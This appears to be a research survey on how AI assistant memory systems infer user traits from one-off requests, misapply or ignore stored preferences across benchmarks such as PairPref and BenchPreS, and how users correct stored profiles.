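An assistant that stores "User is budget-conscious" after one month of cheap dinners seems to make the familiar human mistake of explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances. The fix depends on whether the cause is also the same. If language models have picked up this human habit, they may make the mistake even when the user mentions being between jobs. If they make it only because users rarely mention their circumstances, a few words of explanation should prevent it.

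### What people infer from an assigned essay

The classic evidence for this bias in people comes from Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The essay either defended or criticized Castro. Each student also saw the exam question, which either assigned the writer a side or let the writer choose. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

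When the writer had a free choice, the average estimate was 59.6 for the essay defending Castro and 17.4 for the one criticizing him. When the exam question set the side, the estimates were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap between the two essays shrank from about 42 points to 21, so the readers did allow for the assignment. But if the question alone decided which side the writer took, the gap should have almost disappeared.

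Some readers might have overlooked or doubted the exam question. In a second experiment, Jones and Harris presented the essay as a draft for a college debate and told readers whether the team's adviser had assigned the side. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood the situation. The gap was still 17.6 points, again about half the gap for freely chosen essays. Having readers write an assigned essay themselves first made no systematic difference.

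Readers' estimates varied widely around these averages, most of all for the assigned essay in favour of Castro, a view few of the students shared. Some readers disregarded the essay almost completely, while others gave it more weight than they gave the assignment.

It may be reasonable to infer something about a writer's views from an assigned essay, because a person who can argue well for Castro on demand may have some sympathy with the arguments. Jones and Harris addressed this in a third experiment, which used recorded speeches on racial segregation. Listeners were told that the speaker had received a list of ready-made arguments, but they still tended to infer that speakers believed what they said. Carleton College reports a similar result from more than 20 years of repeating the experiment in classrooms with essays about school vouchers.

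Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, attribute part of the bias to the order in which people make inferences. People first infer a trait that matches someone's behavior, which takes little effort, and then correct for the situation, which takes more. In one experiment they describe, people watched a silent video of a nervous-looking woman, with subtitles showing that she was discussing either her hobbies or her sexual fantasies. Viewers with nothing else to do made allowances for the embarrassing topic. Viewers who had to memorize words while watching judged her to be an anxious person whatever the topic, even when the words were the topics themselves.

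The viewer's purpose also affects the result. Viewers who want to learn about the conversation rather than the woman first infer that the topic is embarrassing, then correct for the possibility that she is an anxious person. A model that writes memory entries is more like the viewers who want to learn about the woman, since its task is to record facts about the user.

Gilbert and Malone warn that such experiments do not show how often people make the error in everyday life, because psychologists choose situations whose power people underestimate. People sometimes overestimate a situation's power. In one study, supervisors who had watched a worker closely attributed too much of the worker's honesty to the surveillance.

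### Four possible causes in an assistant

People often explain each other's actions by character, and models may have learned this habit from human writing. A model with this habit would read too much into a request even if the user gave the reason for it in the same message. It would also read too much into people's actions outside memory tasks, for example when someone asked it what a stranger was like.

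The designers' instructions may be responsible instead. *MemBubble*'s extraction prompt instructs the model to extract every piece of "durable" information about the user, although it adds that finding nothing is valid and common. *EverMemOS* (2026), a memory system, keeps a profile with one field for explicit facts and another for "implicit traits", meaning preferences and habits. A model that has to maintain a traits field will probably infer traits to put in it.

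Designers also have practical reasons to use traits. *PACIFIC* (2026), a study of personality and preferences, suggests using personality traits as a "compression layer" for long histories, much as a friend can predict what someone wants without recalling every past event. In support, it reports that accuracy fell from 61.75% to 59.5% when the number of preferences in a model's prompt rose from 5 to 25. That small drop is weak grounds for replacing what people said with a guess about their personality.

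A simpler explanation is that the assistant doesn't know why the user is asking. Jones and Harris's readers had the exam question in front of them, but an assistant that receives "Give me bands like Nirvana" has no such information. The remaining possibility is that the assistant knew the reason but lost it when it condensed its notes.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | If the user gives the reason in the same message | What should reduce the error |
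|---|---|---|
| Habit learned from human text | The error persists, even with neutral instructions | Having the model reason about the situation first |
| Instructions to store lasting facts | The error persists under those instructions | Asking for a dated record of each request and its reason |
| Ignorance of the situation | The error disappears | Learning the reason from the user |
| Loss of detail in summarizing | The first entry is right but the later summary is wrong | Keeping the original message |

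### What tests of language models have found

The most relevant evidence on the habit explanation comes from tests of "explaining away", which means judging one possible cause of an event less likely after learning that another was present. Jones and Harris's readers did too little of this.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students. The problems described two independent causes of the same effect, in stories about the economy, the weather or society, and asked for probabilities. The amount of explaining away is:

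P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

In the dinner case, E is the request, C₁ is thrift and C₂ is the lost job. The formula gives how much lower the probability of thrift is when the job is known to have been lost than when it is known not to have been. The difference was about 0.1 for the students' answers and larger for most models.

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Of the 30 models tested, 27 explained away, and 24 of those did so more than people do. Older models were less consistent. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3 explained away at least partially, while Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 did not.

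These results count against the idea that models simply inherit the human error, but they come from problems about things like interest rates, and a model might reason differently about people. When Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt, many models explained away less, and step-by-step reasoning largely reversed this. A memory system could face a similar problem, since it may have to pick out a user's reason from a long chat about other things. The irrelevant text had an effect similar to that of memorizing words while watching the video, but this does not establish that models infer a trait first and correct it afterwards.

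They also found that most models treated the causes in the problem as close to a complete explanation, while people allowed more for causes the problem did not mention. A model could therefore make good use of a reason the user gives but allow too little for one the user leaves out, as the user did when asking for bands like Nirvana.

Tests in which models explain conduct have given mixed results. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models blame circumstances for their own failures but blame others for theirs, a pattern psychologists have described in people. Each model read 200 accounts of failures with no clear cause and judged every failure twice, once as the AI agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Each time, it had to blame either the agent or something external.

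In failures involving a human user and an agent, the pattern appeared in 5% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 29% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. In failures between two agents, it appeared in 23% to 31% of cases, depending on the model. The opposite pattern was rarer, at 1% to 10% across both sets, so the difference was not just random inconsistency. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 cases involving a user, so its 5% does not mean it was good at recognizing outside causes.

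*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) also compared the two roles, using scenarios about management decisions. GPT-4o's average score for the fundamental attribution error was 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, a mild bias in the same direction as people's.

Models can differ in whether they favour personal or situational explanations. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) had three open models attribute strangers' successes and failures to effort, ability, task difficulty or luck. Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest, favoured difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B favoured effort and ability.

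*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) reports the opposite of the human bias. The researchers asked older Llama, Mistral and Gemma models which kind of cause matters more for working out what the writer of a social media post intends. All three gave too little weight to personal causes such as the writer's goals. In one example, someone posted a link for owners of horses that needed shelter from a wildfire, and Llama 3 classified the post as a request for help instead of an offer.

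Models can also infer more from an act than people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups of people who had judged a doctor confronted with fraudulent billing. In one group, those who read that the doctor reported the fraud rated the doctor's desire to help others no higher than those who read that the doctor kept quiet. The models' ratings of that motive were 0.65 to 3.52 points higher on a six-point scale when the doctor reported the fraud. As in the Nirvana entry, the models drew an inference from a single act, but it was about the motive for that act rather than a lasting trait.

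### Why these tests say little about memory entries

Many of the tests make the model choose whether the person or the situation caused an action. Gilbert and Malone criticize such questions because every action depends on both. A golf ball rolls across the green because it is round and because somebody hit it, and which cause people mention may depend on what they want to know. Similarly, a user may ask for cheap dinners both because they lost a job and because they would rather economize than borrow. Either answer could be right, and the choice doesn't show whether the model would predict the same request in six months.

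Writing a memory entry also differs from answering a questionnaire about why a stranger acted a certain way. A memory system receives the user's own request, often among many other messages, and has to decide whether to store anything and how to word it, without being asked why the user made the request. Models that answer such a question well may still write bad entries, just as models in MirageBench could identify what was reasonable to infer and then invent much more in a letter.

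A model's answers can be misleading even when they match people's. The models in Wu and Dreher's study ranked the doctor's moral character across the different choices largely as people did, but inferred different motives. Similarly, a model could pass a questionnaire on correspondence bias without handling users' requests as a sensible person would.

### Which explanation fits best

When a user gives no reason for a request, the most plausible explanation for the error is that the assistant didn't know the reason. An assistant that never learned that the music was for a nephew has not made the mistake that Jones and Harris found, because their readers knew about the assignment and made too little use of it. The assistant's profile would still be just as wrong as if it had known about the nephew and ignored that fact.

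Gilbert and Malone use the term "correspondence bias" more broadly, counting ignorance of the situation as one of its four causes, and perhaps the main one. In one of their examples, spectators watched a quiz in which one player wrote questions from their own specialist knowledge and another tried to answer them. The spectators judged the question-writers brighter because they did not appreciate how much the rules favoured the question-writers. By that definition, an uninformed assistant could also be biased, but the remedy would still be to give it more information about the situation.

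However, ignorance does not fully explain the entry's wording. An assistant can know that people often ask for things on someone else's behalf and still write "User likes Nirvana", which does not allow for that possibility. It could instead have written "User asked for bands like Nirvana, reason unknown". The certainty could come from instructions to store lasting facts or from the tendency to underrate unmentioned causes.

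Ignorance also doesn't explain errors that occur when the user did give the relevant detail. In the tests by Panthi and colleagues, mem0 often dropped "for now" when it wrote an entry, before it merged any notes. This suggests that the cause is the instructions or a learned way of writing about people. Merging can then remove details that the original entry kept.

A strong, general tendency to explain requests by traits has the least support of the four possible causes. It fits poorly with the results on explaining away and with a small test by Lu and colleagues, in which specially trained models always recorded that a present was for the user's sister. Ordinary products may still have a weaker tendency. The most likely explanation is that when users give no reason for a request, most errors happen because the assistant doesn't know the reason, and that instructions and summarizing cause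 most of the other errors. This is a judgement from separate studies, since none seems to have compared all four causes in the same system.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could adapt Jones and Harris's design by using two opposite requests, one for the cheapest dinners this month and one for the most luxurious. Some messages would give no reason. In others, the user would explain that the dinners are for a flatmate who has set the budget. A third group would contain an irrelevant remark as long as that explanation, to check whether extra text alone changes the result.

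The same model would write entries under two sets of instructions, one asking for lasting facts about the user and the other for a dated record of what the user requested and why. Researchers would save the profile after the first entry and again after the system had merged that entry with other notes. A separate model, shown only the stored text, would then estimate from 0 to 100 how much the user cares about saving money on their own food. For comparison, the original model would make the same estimate from the user's message, without writing a memory.

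The main measure would be how much of the gap between the two requests remains when the user gives the reason. Suppose the estimates are 80 for cheap dinners and 20 for luxurious ones when the user gives no reason, and 65 and 35 when the user gives one. The gap has fallen from 60 points to 30, so half remains, as it did among Jones and Harris's readers. Since the flatmate set the budget, a good assistant's gap should be close to zero when the user gives the reason.

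If the gap appears without a stated reason but almost disappears with one, whichever instructions are used, the main cause is that the model lacked the reason. If the gap remains despite a stated reason, but only when the instructions ask for lasting facts, the instructions are the cause. If it returns after entries are merged, the reason was lost in the summary. A gap that remains under both sets of instructions and in the direct estimate would be the best evidence of a habit like the human correspondence bias. If the direct estimate is right but the entries are wrong, the model can use the reason but doesn't record it.

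Researchers could also vary how easy the reason is to notice, for example by giving it a sentence of its own. *Correspondence Bias*, a study that included investment decisions, reports that making information about the situation easier to process helped the people most prone to the error.

Outside researchers could run the whole experiment on an open memory system such as mem0. With ChatGPT, they could vary the messages but not OpenAI's instructions for writing memories. They could still test whether giving a reason for a request prevents the error. If it did not, they would struggle to tell whether the error came from a learned habit or from the instructions.

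## Do assistants apply a preference where the situation rules it out?

A memory system could do well in that experiment and still serve its users badly, because a correct entry does as much harm as an overgeneralized one if the assistant applies it everywhere. Suppose the system correctly records that a user hates spending money on food. The user asks what to serve at their parents' golden wedding anniversary, which four siblings are paying for together, and the assistant suggests an inexpensive chickpea stew. A generous user wrongly recorded as "budget-conscious" would get the same unsuitable suggestion.

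Several research teams tested this in 2026 by giving models preferences that were true of an invented user, so any mistake came from how the model used them.

### One preference, one request, two situations

In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in a pair share a stored preference and a user request, and differ only in their circumstances. In one pair, the user wants food mouth-numbingly hot, finds anything milder not worth ordering, and asks "What should I order?" at a noodle place. In the first situation, nobody else is eating from the user's bowl. In the second, the user is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

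The user never asks the assistant to use less chilli, so it has to infer this from the hiccups. The 45 preferences cover food, films, activities, purchases, routines and social life. The changing circumstances include company, money, time and mood. The largest group, 296 pairs, changes who the request is for, which is also what distinguishes a Nirvana fan from an aunt buying a present.

Eight models handled the two situations in separate conversations. Each prompt included the preference among 15 other memories, with an instruction to use memories when relevant but not to force them in. In one version of the test, the models chose from four ready-made replies. One followed the preference, two set it aside (one with an acknowledgment, one without), and one was about something else. In the other version, they wrote their own replies.

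To succeed on a pair, a model had to use the preference where it fitted and ignore it where it didn't. Written answers also had to suit the situation.

| Model | Right in both situations, choosing | Right in both situations, writing | Used the preference in both situations, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
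| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Random choice would succeed on 12.5% of pairs, so most models clearly took the situation into account when choosing among replies. When they wrote their own replies, they usually followed the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 ranked first at choosing replies but sixth at writing them.

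The choosing and writing scores are not directly comparable, because written answers had to meet stricter conditions and the researchers left out some pairs. But the same gap appears within individual pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 719 of the pairs that counted in the writing test, but in 641 of those it used the preference in both written answers.

The researchers also checked whether the answers matched the preferences by coincidence. They removed the memories and had the same judge, another language model, score how much each answer relied on the preference. Across six models, average scores ranged from 8 to 16 out of 100 without the memories and from 65 to 88 with them, so most of the measured use came from the stored preferences.

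### The coffee at the market hall

One example shows what a failure looks like and how debatable it can be to call it one. The assistant has stored that the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, never instant or chain coffee. The user is at the counter of a market hall with a free afternoon and asks what to order. The user's prepaid wristband has enough credit for anything in one version of the situation, and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

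When choosing from the ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 picked an Ethiopian pour-over in the first situation and the house drip coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answers, it again recommended a pour-over in the first situation. In the second, it began with "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on a pastry or something pickled, then walking to a café that pours coffee by hand. The judge decided that both written answers used the preference and that the second did not suit the situation.

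The second answer is clearly flawed because a user who can only afford coffee from an urn may not be able to afford a pastry either. But the advice to skip the coffee is reasonable for someone who "only" drinks the hand-poured kind. Claude satisfied the preference by going outside the limits of the request. Whether that is an error depends on whether the user wanted any coffee now or only a good one.

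The answer also mentions a three-kilometre walk, and both written answers recommend fermented food. Neither detail appears in the preference, the request or the situation, so they may have come from the 15 other memories. If so, Claude used several facts about the user when at most one was relevant to the question.

### Fewer memories and stricter instructions

The models' errors were not mainly due to the length of the memory list. To test whether a long list distracts models from the user's circumstances, the researchers cut it from 16 memories to five, though only in the choosing test and with five models. Four of the models then chose the unsuitable preference slightly more often, while GPT-6 Astra chose it in 11.7% of cases, down from 14.7%. Success on whole pairs changed by between about −2 and +5 percentage points.

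A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true without applying, had more effect on which preferences the models chose. Claude Opus 5 picked the unsuitable preference in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%. It also picked suitable preferences less often, in 67.6% of cases, down from 76.4%. Six other models showed the same side effect, so part of the improvement came from using preferences less in general.

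The stricter instruction helped less with written answers. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra improved most. It used the preference in both situations in 54.0% of pairs, down from 71.0%, and got both answers right in 26.8%, up from 17.9%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both situations slightly more often with the stricter instruction than without it.

Lu, Wu and Zhang suggest that ready-made replies help because they include an acceptable answer that sets the preference aside, which the model would otherwise have to come up with itself. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits the coffee example, where Claude chose the drip coffee when someone else had suggested it.

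Another possibility is that models treat a preference as applicable whenever it is on the same topic as the request, such as a coffee preference when the user is ordering coffee. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. A second classifier also saw the situation and judged relevance and applicability separately. It called the preference relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs, but recommended applying it in 88% of the suitable situations and only 25% of the unsuitable ones. A model can therefore often recognise that a relevant preference doesn't apply if it is asked directly.

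The wording of the memories may also have contributed. "Only drinks" and "not worth ordering" allow no exceptions, and confident wording misled the agents in *Manufactured Confidence*. *PairPref* does not test whether "prefers hand-poured coffee when there is a choice" would have led to better answers.

### When a preference should count for nothing

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark with three labels for how much a preference should affect an answer. A vegetarian's diet should "dominate" the choice of a meal, because ignoring it would make the answer useless. A taste for spicy food should "support" the choice, so a few spicy suggestions are welcome among others. An assistant should "ignore" a love of strong rhythms when the user wants music to fall asleep to.

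People and models labelled one preference at a time. When the right label was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time, while the models chose it between 6% and 38% of the time, even when told to consider whether the preference applied. GPT-5 chose it 12% of the time, although it was right 82% of the time when the preference should dominate.

One of GPT-4.1's written answers shows what can go wrong. A parent who enjoys challenging routes asked for a family-friendly drive with a child, and GPT-4.1 suggested a gravel road, a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall and a trek through a stream, along with a children's fish pond.

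The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their results support this only for written answers, where the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly ignored the preference 38% of the time and the other three did so 2% to 8% of the time. In the labelling test, Qwen2.5-7B scored lowest. All four models are older than those in *PairPref*.

Feng, Gan and colleagues also looked at how an irrelevant memory gets into an answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, then picking one and repeating the process. In their example, a user who likes a lively home and often organises small reunions wants a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words connected with the user's social life, such as "lively" and "reunion", had probabilities close to zero without the memory. With the memory, their probabilities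 were much higher, and the answer drifted towards a party.

The researchers attribute this to models' known tendency to reuse words from their input. That may be right, but they give only one example. The same effect also makes useful personalization possible, since a stored "vegetarian" has to make "lentils" more likely. The example shows how a stored word influences an answer, but not why the model fails to suppress that influence when the present is for a cat.

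### Preferences carried into letters to other people

Assistants also write on a user's behalf to people who have never seen the user's profile. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users. Each profile contained about 150 facts and five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote to 39 kinds of recipient, including tax officials, lawyers and lenders. With five preferences per message, this made 1,950 checks of whether a model had used a preference.

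The models applied unsuitable preferences in 38% to 86% of cases. One application for a personal loan opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and a message to a property insurer introduced its sender as Rambo. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting does not explain these errors. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, but it also applied only half of the suitable preferences. GPT-5.2 was best at distinguishing suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, applying 87% of the former and 41% of the latter.

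In these errors, the assistant applies a preference beyond its scope. A user who likes jokes in the assistant's replies hasn't said whether they want them in letters to a bank. These errors seem easier to prevent than those in *PairPref*, since an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 86% to 13%. This may be because an assistant can drop an emoji without changing the rest of a letter, but to set aside a coffee preference it has to recommend a different coffee.

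### Questions that have nothing to do with the preference

A memory can also turn up in an answer on an unrelated subject. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OP-Bench* by comparing models with and without memory. They took 20 users from a set of long written dialogues and created 1,700 questions to test for irrelevant personal details, excessive agreement with the user and repetitive answers. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system.

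On questions unrelated to the user's interests, such as a keen cook asking about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory, 78 with a simple search of past conversations, and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate system. With the simple search, the score fell further, to 59, on "baiting" questions, which resemble a user's interests but are not about the user. Some drop was inevitable, because a model without memories can't bring them up, so the size of the drop is more informative than the fact that there was one.

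Part of the problem was that the memory systems retrieved entries even when none fit the question. The models then gave each piece of memory text more than twice as much attention, on average, as each piece of the question. Attention is the numerical weight a model gives to earlier text when it produces the next word. This is consistent with the memories reducing the question's influence on the answer, but it does not prove that they caused the errors.

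*PersistBench* tests whether memories from one area of a user's life, such as school, wrongly affect answers about another, such as health. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. One recurring mistake was applying the user's traits to other people, the reverse of the mistake in Google's concert-ticket example.

The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a model as failing if one of its three answers was bad, so the 53% doesn't estimate how often models fail this way in everyday use. When the researchers randomly swapped the memories between test cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. Most unrelated memories therefore cause far fewer failures than the ones in the test.

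### Preferences that assistants recall but do not use

Assistants also make the opposite mistake. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people, counting health conditions such as allergies as preferences. They tested each one twice. A "know" question might be "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and the matching "act" request might ask for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. The main measure was:

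utilization rate = preferences both recalled and acted on / all preferences recalled

Some of the 16 systems could read the whole conversation history, while others relied on a separate memory. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% when it had the full history and 55% when it used the memory system Mem0. Rates were lowest for health and medical preferences, where missing one can do the most harm. In the paper's opening example, an assistant stores a peanut allergy mentioned in an email and later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

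A follow-up test helps reconcile these results with *PairPref*, which they seem to contradict. The researchers took 722 cases in which the system using Mem0 had recalled a preference without acting on it, and gave GPT-4o-mini progressively more help. In 31% of cases, supplying the original conversation was enough for the model to act on the preference, so the memory system had failed to retrieve what the model needed. In another 53%, the model acted only after the researchers stated the preference in plain words. In the remaining 16%, it failed even then.

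So in 84% of these failures, GPT-4o-mini acted on the preference once it had the right conversation or a plain statement. *PairPref* gives models a plain statement from the start, and they usually fail by following it too readily. A preference seems likely to influence the answer, whether or not it should, if it reaches the model as a short, clear note, but it may have no influence if it stays buried in an old email or is never retrieved. This explanation is based on one memory system and one fairly weak model, so it may not hold for the newer models in *PairPref*.

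The two tests also differ in how obviously the information about the user relates to the request. A preference for hand-poured coffee shares a topic with a request for coffee, even when the user can't afford hand-poured coffee. A pollen allergy relates to a picnic only through knowledge of where pollen comes from. An assistant that decides what to use by matching topics would therefore apply the coffee preference too often and the allergy too rarely. The follow-up test gives this idea some support, because retrieval caused 49% of the failures, more than any other cause, even when users had stated their preferences explicitly.

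If so, making an assistant rely more or less on memory overall would mostly trade one error for the other. In *BenchPreS*, models that applied more of the suitable preferences also tended to apply more of the unsuitable ones. In *PersistBench*, GPT-4o leaked memories in only 13% of cases but failed to make full use of helpful ones in 53%. But Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both, with rates of 18% and 2%, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

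The scoring in *Know It, Act on It* would not penalize an assistant for applying a preference where it is irrelevant. The preference should matter in every "act" request, so an assistant that mentioned pollen in every answer could get full marks.

### How far to trust the verdicts

None of these benchmarks followed real users over time. Language models generated most of the profiles and requests, and the test cases are deliberately difficult. Half the situations in *PairPref* rule out a preference that matches the topic of the request, and such situations may be rare in ordinary life. If they made up one request in fifty and an assistant mishandled 85% of them, fewer than 2% of its answers would go wrong for this reason. Feng, Gan and colleagues also examined failures from a commercial assistant and found similar errors, but those cases were already known to be bad, so they do not show how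 common such errors are.

Language models also did most of the scoring. *BenchPreS* and *Know It, Act on It* compared samples of the models' verdicts with human judgements and found good agreement. In *PairPref*, nobody checked the scores for written answers. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had also helped to decide which pairs belonged in the test, so any bias in how it judges when a preference applies could affect both the questions and the scores.

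Random mistakes by the judge would not explain the low scores. Success on a pair depends on four judgements, two about whether the answers used the preference and two about whether they suited the situation. If each judgement were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect assistant would still succeed on about 66% of pairs (0.9⁴), whereas the best model succeeded on 18.3%. A consistent bias could lower scores more, for example if the judge counted any trace of a preference as use.

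The researchers also excluded a pair if either answer was ambiguous, meaning it offered two options without choosing between them, such as a hot dish for a user eating alone and a mild one for sharing. Such an answer could be the best one when the assistant is unsure, but it earns no credit in the scores. Ambiguous answers and invalid outputs together removed between 74 and 216 pairs per model.

Whether a preference applies is often a matter of opinion. Two people reviewed 200 of the *PairPref* pairs and agreed on this in 99% of situations. But the researchers had rewritten situations in 107 of those pairs before the review, while the models were tested on the original wording. In 16 of the rewritten pairs, both reviewers thought the preference applied in the situation meant to rule it out and not in the other, while all 93 unchanged pairs passed the review.

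RPEval's labelling process favours the language model's opinion. When a human annotator disagreed with the model's label, the researchers showed the annotator the model's reasoning and asked whether they wanted to change their mind. The researchers kept the example only if every dissenting annotator did so. In one example, a parent who values protein asks for fresh dishes for a child who has started to like vegetables. The benchmark treats the parent's preference as irrelevant and marks GPT-4.1 down for suggesting a vegetable omelette and a beef salad, although many parents would be happy with either.

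Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases on which their three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, gave the same verdict. This makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but removes borderline cases, like the desk that divided participants in Tonni and Shahid's pilot. The user is the best judge of such cases, but none of these benchmarks asked people to assess answers against their own preferences.

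## How do users correct a profile, and do the corrections hold?

Users know better than any benchmark whether a preference applies to them, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let them change what the assistant has stored. But deleting "User is budget-conscious" from the profile leaves the original request for a month of cheap dinners in the chat history. Users also have to find out that the line exists, which is often the hardest part.

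### What the controls change

By October 2026 the three assistants had much the same basic controls. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) groups these controls by how much each one covers. Users can switch off memory, or the assistant's access to past chats, for the whole account. They can review what it has stored and delete individual items. They can also start a conversation that doesn't add to memory, called Temporary Chat in ChatGPT and Gemini and Incognito Chat in Claude.

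Each control has a drawback. Someone who switches memory off to get rid of a wrong trait also loses useful entries, such as one about a peanut allergy. Deleting individual entries works only for the ones the user finds. A temporary chat protects only people who choose it before they start typing, and someone looking for cheap dinners has little reason to expect the assistant to store that request as a lasting trait.

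ChatGPT's newer memory also has a summary page where, according to OpenAI, users can correct or dismiss details, add information about themselves, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. ChatGPT should also remember instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again".

An instruction like that limits how ChatGPT uses a memory. This suits Del Rosario's case, since he really was getting divorced and only wanted to stop hearing about it, but it works poorly when the recorded trait is false. If a user wrongly recorded as thrifty says "don't bring up my budget", ChatGPT might keep choosing cheap restaurants and just stop explaining why.

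The summary can omit details, so a user could read all of it, find nothing wrong, and still get answers influenced by something it leaves out.

| What the user does | What it changes | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects or dismisses a detail in ChatGPT's summary | What ChatGPT should assume from then on | The original chat and related inferences |
| Deletes a stored entry | That entry | The original chat and any summary based on it |
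| Corrects the assistant in a chat | The current answer, and the profile if the system stores the correction | The old entry, alongside the new one |
| Uses a temporary or incognito chat | Whether that chat feeds memory | Everything already in the profile |
| Switches memory off | Whether later answers draw on memory | Past chats, which the assistant may use again if the user switches memory back on |

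### Can a deleted trait come back?

Deleting an entry from ChatGPT's original saved memories was probably a lasting correction in most cases. ChatGPT wrote those entries only during a conversation, so a finished chat about dinners would not produce a new entry after the user deleted the old one.

Dreaming made this less certain because the background process goes back over the chat history. If the dinner chat is still there, the process could draw the same conclusion again, unless the system keeps a record that the user rejected it. The option to dismiss a detail suggests that ChatGPT keeps such a record, but it is unclear how long a dismissal lasts or whether it would also block a reworded version such as "User looks for good value".

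Deleting the chat as well would remove the evidence, but the user would lose the recipes. A better option may be to add the reason and end date that the profile lacks, for example "I only wanted cheap dinners in March 2026, when I was between jobs". A flat denial is riskier because the system could turn "I'm not budget-conscious" into "User doesn't mind spending", which would overgeneralize in the other direction.

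With Gemini's Personal Intelligence, the evidence for a mistaken trait may be outside the user's chats. In Google's example of the heavy-metal tickets for a brother, the receipt would still be in Gmail after the user corrected Gemini, and Gemini could find it again. Few people would delete a receipt to correct their profile.

A correction may also miss copies of the profile. If a user has moved a profile into Gemini with the import tool that Gaertner describes, correcting it later in the old assistant would not change the imported text. Google's demonstration shows the text in a box above an "Add memory" button, so the user can read and correct it before adding it. Gaertner contrasts such a log with a friend, who also misremembers things but "checks in".

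No published study seems to have measured how often deleted inferences return. A simple test would be to delete an entry but keep the chat it came from, use the assistant normally for a few weeks, and then check both the profile and the answers for the trait.

### What users have told researchers

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Participants complained that assistants remembered things wrongly or used them in the wrong place. One participant's old questions about combustion kept appearing in unrelated course material. Another objected to how the system summarized and thought that memory "should be user-edited".

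Participants had a different concern about inferences, because they had never typed that information themselves. One was sure that the model could infer his profession from his questions. Others wanted to see what the model had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inferences.

Several participants did not know enough about memory to use the controls. Some believed that memory ended with each conversation, and one was unsure whether the feature existed. Another had switched it on but "never opened the management interface". Even a participant who knew how to delete a memory doubted that it would disappear from the company's database.

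The sample was mostly young and highly educated, so other users may know even less. Some of the complaints may also be unrelated to stored profiles. One participant said the assistant kept rewriting code to meet his first requirement until he started over in "a completely new environment", which sounds like a problem within a single long conversation.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, came closer to addressing one-off requests. They built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history, draws conclusions about the person and links each conclusion to the messages it was based on. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 of these conclusions about themselves.

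One participant found that the tool had treated a single request as a continuing pattern of behaviour. She wanted to be able to reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." This is the clearest published case of a user recognizing the error and knowing how to correct it. Another participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

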